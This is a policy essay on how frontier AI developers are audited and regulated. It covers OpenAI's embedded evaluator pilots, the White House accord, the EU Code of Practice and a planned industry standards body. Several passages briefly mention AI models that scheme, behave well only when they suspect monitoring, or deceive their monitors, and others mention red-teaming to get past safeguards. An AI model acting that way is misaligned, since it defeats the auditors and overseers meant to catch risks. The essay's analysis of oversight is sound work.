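Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than Altman promised.

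Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published unusually clear terms for a review of OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

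Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate reasons, but a company could also use this power to keep out auditors it expects to be tough. Transluce can appeal disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the full report, but the public version can't include results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

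Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes it harder to report a problem that only a few employees know about. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

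METR's task is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's research could still make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

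The table compares the terms that METR and Transluce accepted with the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Researchers, at random | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement; OpenAI approves individual staff |
| Who paid | A central pool | No fee; free use of Anthropic's models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
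| What the auditor could see | The plant and its emissions | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Who could hold back findings | Nobody; reports went to the regulator | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing public on internal-only models |
| How it could end | The plant could not dismiss the auditor | Anthropic can revoke access | Ends after six weeks; a planned follow-up needs OpenAI's cooperation |

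OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which let OpenAI request a delay before an assessor publishes. A delay can be sensible if a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. But a finding published after a model's release is much less useful for deciding whether to release the model.

### How the companies would choose auditors in future

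Anthropic and Google have each proposed a permanent system of audits. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the plans of five developers and finds that Anthropic's gives the most detail on how to keep assessors independent, including assigning them at random. Under Google's plan, established audit firms would visit once a year and at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process. The plan also gives audited companies three procedural protections. Meta's statement does not mention outside audits.

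Anthropic's proposal is closer to what worked in Gujarat, but it would be harder to carry out. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the experiment than the researchers needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model competently, and much of the expertise is inside the companies that need auditing. If only three evaluators qualify, a developer can get to know all of them and has little reason to worry about which one is drawn at random. Random selection would also achieve little if developers could decide who enters the pool, or reject the evaluator drawn by refusing to approve its staff.

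Google's choice of established firms has some advantages. A large audit firm has thousands of other customers and a reputation to protect, so by the earlier calculation it has much more to lose from exposure. It also knows how to examine records and interview staff. But size did not stop Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, from approving Enron's misleading accounts. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Accenture's position at Anthropic shows how easily a big firm acquires other business with a developer.

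A larger weakness is the standard these firms would apply, because a company that promises less can pass more easily. Responsible Care's auditors also checked management systems, with no emissions limit to enforce, and researchers found no effect on pollution. Google's approach would be more useful if someone other than the company set the minimum process. Even then, an auditor could confirm that a developer had run every required test without knowing whether the tests were any good.

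### What carries over from factories to AI

The case for not letting companies choose their own auditors applies well to AI, because it depends on the auditor's incentives and not on what the auditor measures. The lesson about money needs some adjustment, because METR and Transluce depend on access to unreleased models for their research, and only developers can give it. Continued access can therefore reward leniency, just as repeat fees can. A central fund would not remove that pressure unless auditors were also guaranteed future access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

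Rechecking is much harder. Two engineers who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, and a large gap suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. AI has no comparable measure of the risk that people will lose control of a system. Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that her field has no settled methods for this and that companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove.

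In its work at Anthropic, METR estimated that one measure of model ability was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that other defensible ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A lenient auditor could choose the method that gave 1.1 without stating anything false. Nobody could fairly cut that auditor's pay for inaccuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, because nobody has a correct figure to compare the estimate with.

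AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Gujarat's plants could similarly switch on their filters for the day of an audit, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. The engineering colleges prevented this by arriving unannounced. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably to examine records of a model's ordinary work inside the company, which Apollo plans to do at OpenAI. This would not catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects monitoring, but the records cover far more situations than a set of tests can.

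Auditors also need to look inside the company because a model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. The risk also depends heavily on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't assess either. AI auditors therefore need more access than pollution inspectors do, which gives companies more chances to refuse and more secrets to redact.

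Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the work and spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. Publication would be a good substitute for repeat measurements, but METR could not publish much of the evidence that mattered most at Anthropic. A second team with the same access could instead review the unredacted evidence and publish its own verdict. The colleges that did Gujarat's rechecks were not allowed to work as auditors for those plants, so they had no future customers to please. OpenAI's four assessors mostly work on different questions, and all need OpenAI's permission to return.

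## What do existing and planned AI bodies require of frontier developers?

In the United States, frontier developers have promised to monitor their models and hire outside auditors, but nobody has announced a penalty for breaking these promises. The EU's Code of Practice is stronger because it is backed by a law that the European Commission can enforce by fining developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards authority modelled on FINRA, but without the government supervision that gives FINRA much of its power.

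| Arrangement | Who wrote it | Whom it covers | What they must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Its members | Share warnings about threats and weaknesses | No outsider | No announced penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company leaders and the White House | Six signatories | Monitor models, hire an auditor, involve the board | An auditor the company hires | No announced penalty |
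| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation, after private talks | Nobody formally | Nothing specific | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | 13 independent experts, after wide consultation | Companies that sign; the law behind it covers the rest | Assess and limit severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, for some models, outside evaluators | Fines for breaking the law behind it |
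| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown | Reportedly, meet standards for testing and incident reports | Reportedly, auditors the Authority certifies | Unknown |

### A forum for sharing warnings

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies, so it is not a multistakeholder body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes advice on testing models for dangerous abilities and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

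In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to misuse models, and worrying new abilities. If one company discovers a trick that makes its model explain how to build a weapon, the others can check whether the trick works on theirs. Every member benefits from such warnings, so the Forum can probably get companies to share them without threats. Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents for a similar reason.

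The Forum has little power to make a member act against its commercial interests, such as by delaying a release, because it has neither outside auditors nor any announced penalty. Outsiders also can't judge how well members share warnings, because the warnings are confidential. Three of the four founders now want a separate standards authority, so they evidently don't expect the Forum to do that job.

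### What six companies promised at the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.

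Each company committed to adopt controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into computer systems. It also committed to have outsiders assess whether the controls work and an independent board committee review its progress.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted the principles. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", but it has no enforcement mechanism. According to Duball, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for misleading the public.

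The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December each company must form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

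The promise to hire an auditor is better than most because outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept it. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside assessors working in their offices or about to start, so a new auditor at Nvidia or xAI would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

A company could also keep the promise without getting a serious audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does lack these rules. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask an auditor to examine only the controls the developer knows are good. Accenture could presumably qualify as Anthropic's auditor even though it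 is also a large customer. Each company also writes its own minimum standards and could set them low.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the accord is a step towards something stronger. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it leaves room for a federal law. Trump still opposed such a law when he announced the accord.

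### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted eight commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies signed later.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI did best, with 83% of the available points, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero for this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

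A company that scored zero may have protected its models well but not disclosed how, partly to avoid helping thieves. The study therefore can't establish how many promises companies broke, but it shows that two years later the public often had no way to tell.

Reports on new models are easier to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the early release as experimental, and did not publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. The dispute was partly over what counts as a release, which Google could decide for itself because no outside body had that job.

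Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the 2024 Seoul pledge, 12 had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from each would have scored 52%. The standard was demanding, and the researchers assessed only what the documents said, not what the companies did. Still, the results suggest that the Seoul deadline did much more to get frameworks published than to make them thorough.

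The promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is of the same kind. Outsiders will know within weeks who has hired one, but they will need to see the auditor's instructions and findings to judge whether the promise was worthwhile.

### Ten principles from a royal summit

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are too general for a company to break. King Charles met AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society.

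*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles, which include that AI must serve people and the environment and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Caution at the frontier is "common sense", but the principles don't specify how much caution is enough. A developer could claim to have followed them whether it delayed a dangerous model by a week or a year.

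The Ditchley Foundation did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation. There is also no list of signatories, as Faisal (2026) notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, so nobody can accuse a particular company of breaking its word. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot know whether companies weakened the text.

The principles may still give critics something to quote. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, welcomed them by saying that AI developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Campaigners can cite that statement if OpenAI rushes a model release.

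### How Europe wrote a code with a law behind it

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The duties are broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them.

The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting process in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment and finished in July 2025, more than two months late. Unlike FSC's members, the participants had no vote on the result, and the EU authorities decided whether to accept it.

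Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models broadly. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A company that signs the safety chapter must analyse four risks in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
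- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

The company must also send the AI Office a report on each of these models and tell it about serious incidents. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The list of risks became shorter during drafting. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft neglected the threat to reliable information. The final text partly reversed the change by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but it gives them more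 freedom to decide which of these need a full analysis.

The final text also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already met the Code's requirements, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can test a frontier model.

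In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, accused the Commission of giving developers privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had to make their case in writing or in large online meetings. The Commission had justified the workshops by describing developers as the main addressees of the Code, and it pointed out that everyone could comment on the drafts. The AI Act itself gives the groups different roles, letting the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process".

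Developers had better access, but it is less clear that they captured the Code. Dropping discrimination from the compulsory list suited them, but it also had a legal basis, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Developers also failed to remove the duties to report incidents and use outside evaluators, and one of the largest rejected the final Code.

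That company was Meta, which cited legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the Act. About 26 companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It published its final safety framework later in August, after missing its own May deadline. Signing may have prompted xAI to finish, though it had already promised a framework in Seoul.

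Meta still has to obey the AI Act after rejecting the Code, and must show in some other way that it does. Developers that reject the Code cannot choose an easier law if they want to sell their models in Europe.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents and test models. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

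A company can't be fined merely for departing from the Code, because the fines are for breaking the Act. Signing mainly gives it a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office promised to be patient during the first year with signatories that acted in good faith. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months in December 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

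### From a federal regulator to a private one

The original plan for an American AI regulator modelled on FINRA involved the government. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body, funded by AI companies, in which independent technical experts would examine frontier models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cybersecurity and biological threats, and it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the models became too dangerous.

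The Trump administration was already discussing a version of this. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Officials had not decided how to fund it, which tests it would use or what the SEC would do. The SEC regulates securities, and it is hard to see how its existing powers would let it stop the release of an AI model.

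Frontier developers had their own reasons to want such a regulator. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A regulator with published tests would be more predictable and would give companies more say in the rules. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan. Their support suggests that they preferred it to sudden government orders, but it doesn't show that they wanted a regulator that could overrule them.

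The White House version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had meanwhile been holding their own talks, which began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to the Straits Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

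Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stays out, the new body's rules will not cover one of the largest developers unless the government or Meta's customers insist on them.

In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

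Nobody has said publicly what the Authority could do to a company that ignored those standards. It might publish the company's name, withdraw a certificate or expel it, but a developer could survive all of these if customers and governments did not care. Unless a law made membership compulsory, as it is for FINRA's brokerages, the Authority would depend on its members' consent.

If the three founders pay for the Authority and choose its board, it will be a self-regulatory organisation, not a multistakeholder body. Because the Authority would certify auditors, the founders would then have some control over who may check them. They could use that control to exclude incompetent firms, but also to exclude strict ones.

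The Authority could define who counts as an independent auditor, which would fill the gap that Desai found in the White House accord. But the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, and the Authority may not exist by then. They will probably choose auditors before they write the rules about auditors, which gives them a reason to write rules that their existing auditors already meet.

People outside the companies' leadership have been asking for standards too, without much coordination. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI oversight from the second half of 2026. In one, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help "buy time" to deal with new risks. In another, a network of AI evaluators called for standard and enforceable conditions for outside evaluation. Few people signed more than one letter,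 and the groups had different priorities. If the founders invited outsiders to help run the Authority, they would have no obvious group to negotiate with and could choose whoever they found easiest to work with.

### Which companies would let a regulator stop a release?

Developers publicly agree that frontier AI needs some oversight, but disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a model. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues.

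| Company | Who would oversee frontier models | Could they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Microsoft | A new licensing body | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| OpenAI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing government testing centre | OpenAI does not address this |
| Google | A new body that industry funds and government supervises | Not at its own discretion; developers certify their own models |
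| Meta | The government would get early access to models, with no review before release | No |

Google has proposed a regulator called the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements, and auditors might check this later. Self-certification would be quick and would limit political interference, but a dangerous model could be in use before an auditor discovered that its certificate was wrong. In July, Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had proposed a stronger body whose experts would examine the models.

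Anthropic has published the strictest of the recent positions. It wants an agency that could block models, a requirement that companies report stolen model weights within 15 days, legal protection for whistleblowers across the industry, and an arms-control-style treaty with China to slow AI that improves itself.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove for slower dangers that tests might reveal, such as a model that has learned to deceive its monitors but hasn't yet done any damage. The bill also would not have required evaluators to have a licence.

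The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic says it opposes that unless the federal law is at least as strong. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The first version may have been a compromise meant to win votes, or it may have been badly drafted. Either way, a company's bill is better evidence of what it will accept than its essays are, because in a bill the company has to specify who can stop whom, and on what evidence.

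OpenAI wants to use state laws as a bridge to a national standard, with each law requiring a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews. This could produce binding rules sooner than waiting for Congress, but it leaves open who would decide if OpenAI and the federal testers disagreed about whether a model was safe to release.

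Microsoft's 2023 proposal for licences goes furthest, since it would cover data centres that train powerful models as well as the models themselves. Microsoft's position may have changed since then. Licences could also suit a company with money and lawyers, because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford.

Meta opposes review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a model were delayed "even by a month". It would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials might then learn of a danger earlier than they would from a test at the end, but they would have no power to act on it. Meta's policy statement did not mention outside audits, but seven weeks later the company signed an accord that requires one. It could sign without giving up its main position because the accord does not let an auditor delay a release.

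The three founders of the Standards Authority therefore start from different positions. Anthropic accepts in principle that someone else should be able to block its models, Google prefers that developers certify themselves, and OpenAI has not committed itself. If each founder has a veto over the rules, the Authority will probably get the weakest powers that any of them prefers.

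## What could make a frontier developer obey such a body?

The planned Standards Authority will be only as strict as its founders want unless developers face serious consequences for refusing its rules. A law could do most to create those consequences, because it can cover training and internal use as well as release, and a developer can't escape it by resigning from the Authority. Government contracts, insurers and customers could add pressure, but mostly over the models a developer sells. Developers can't safely rely instead on agreeing among themselves to hold models back, because competition law restricts such agreements.

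### How AI differs from timber, domain names and user data

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. This makes a private regulator easier to start, because five or six signatures could cover most of the frontier, but it also makes each company harder to discipline. ICANN can drop one of its 3,000 registrars without much disruption, whereas a body that expelled Google would lose a large part of what it was set up to regulate.

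Secrecy makes frontier developers harder to regulate. Campaigners can follow a log truck or study a satellite image, and one group's investigation started the case that led FSC to cut ties with Schweighofer, but outsiders have no similar way to watch a training run. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

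A model can also do harm while its developer is using it internally, before any sale. Labels and sales contracts affect a company only when it sells something, so a regulator that can only block sales may act too late.

Some of that harm may also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Checks before release therefore matter more than penalties. Fear of a shared disaster could make developers more willing to police one another, as it did with nuclear operators, but those operators competed much less than AI developers do.

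Fast technical change favours private bodies over treaties. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. But private bodies can be slow too. ICANN took five years to turn a request for action on expiring domain names into a binding rule, and an AI rule that took as long could apply to models that are no longer in use.

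National security gives governments a reason to support a regulator, but makes it harder to run one openly. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset. Tests of frontier models soon would produce such information, and a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. The body might have to withhold its most important findings from its own civil society members.

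Foreign rivals make regulation harder, because a developer that waits may fall behind one outside the scheme. Opponents of regulation also cite these rivals as a reason to have no rules at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

China regulates its AI developers, contrary to what the claim often assumes. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Such rules show that a government can regulate AI in detail and still compete, although they serve censorship as well as safety and don't show that China would slow work on its most capable models.

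### Six sources of leverage

| Source | Who controls it | What refusal would cost | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Fines, or permission to operate | Training, internal use and release, if the law covers them |
| Government purchasing | Ministries and agencies | Public contracts | Mainly the models the government buys |
| Liability and insurance | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Damages, or loss of cover | Harm at any stage, but usually after it happens |
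| Cloud and chip contracts | Suppliers and export officials | Computing power | Training, internal use and release |
| Listing rules | Stock exchanges and the SEC | Easy access to investors | Any policy the exchange makes a company adopt or report |
| Customer demand | Mainly large corporate buyers | Sales | Mainly released models |

Legislation could compel a developer to obey, and California already has a law that covers some of what developers do internally. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little to a company that raises billions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's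 choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

A legislature could also make membership in an AI body compulsory, as Congress did for FINRA. Under Google's July proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. That condition would give the body real power over products. But unless the law also covered training and internal use, a developer could still train a more dangerous model and use it internally without the body's approval.

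When a government buys AI, it can attach conditions to the contract without regulating the whole industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, but that AI faces no equivalent of the safety reviews and independent tests that new weapons must pass.

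An agency could require a certificate covering a supplier's whole company, including its training sites, much as FSC's policy on cutting ties covers uncertified land. But a developer with large commercial sales could refuse and lose only a small part of its income, and the agency might drop the condition if it badly wanted the model.

The threat of a lawsuit works even on developers that haven't joined the body, but it weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. On purely financial grounds, it would be justified in spending no more than that to remove the risk.

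Insurers have a reason to inspect a customer before anything goes wrong. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence as ways to put a price on AI risk. INPO's ratings already influence what nuclear operators pay for insurance. But an insurer may avoid a risk it can't estimate, and in late 2025 some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. Insurance would give a regulator strong leverage only if developers had to buy it.

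*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises a different worry, that successful private regulation could discourage governments from building their own expertise. It adds that private regulation can work better when companies fear government intervention, so a government without that expertise might weaken the private system too.

Cloud and chip suppliers could put safety terms in their contracts with developers. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to ICANN's root zone, because a developer can't train a frontier model without it. But suppliers profit from selling as much of it as they can. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have stakes in leading developers, and Google designs its own chips. Suppliers would probably enforce safety terms only if a government required it.

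Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to building monitoring into chips, which could create a security weakness or let governments spy on users. Ball is more positive about a proposal to give data centres faster building permits in return for strict cybersecurity. That would help protect model weights during training but would not test what a model can do.

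**Listing rules.** The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), the standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards.

These requirements could cover internal use, since they concern the company's policies as well as its products. But a developer that dislikes them can list its shares elsewhere. The Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents the exchange as an option for companies that want to show commitment to higher standards, and says listed companies write their own policies under its principles. The exchange's first two listings, Asana and Twilio, were already on the New York Stock Exchange.

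The same rule at Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange would be much harder to avoid, but a court might strike it down. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's board diversity rules because they had too little to do with the aims of securities law. An AI rule would be more likely to survive if it dealt with risks to investors, but it would then leave out some risks to everyone else. Gadinis (2026) describes Anthropic's share offering as a test of AI accountability, but investors can enforce only the duties that a company has taken on or that the law imposes on it.

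**Customer demand.** Ball thinks a government-backed certificate could matter more to developers than a fine, because they need corporate customers' trust, especially in regulated industries. This is plausible for risks that the customers themselves face. A bank will care whether a model leaks its data, but it has much less reason to ask about the developer's internal experiments. The bank may also hesitate to drop a developer if only a few companies offer models good enough for its work.

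### Private regulators with a government licence

Hadfield and Clark propose combining the force of law with private expertise. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what regulation must achieve and licenses several private regulators to do it. Each developer must hire one of them but can choose which, and switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government suspends or revokes the licence of any that miss its targets.

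They apply the idea to biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which tries to get past a model's safeguards. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would keep re-evaluating the companies and could add more precise measures as the science improved.

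The division of labour answers an objection to the companies' own standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark argue that private bodies have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is a political question. They also hope a paying market will attract investors and engineers whom a government could not recruit. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

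Hadfield and Clark's scheme suits frontier AI less well than it suits some other industries. They suggest a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the government could have as many regulators to supervise as companies, which would save it little work. They acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to sustain real competition among regulators. Licensing the same regulators in several countries would not solve this if the regulators all wanted the same few customers.

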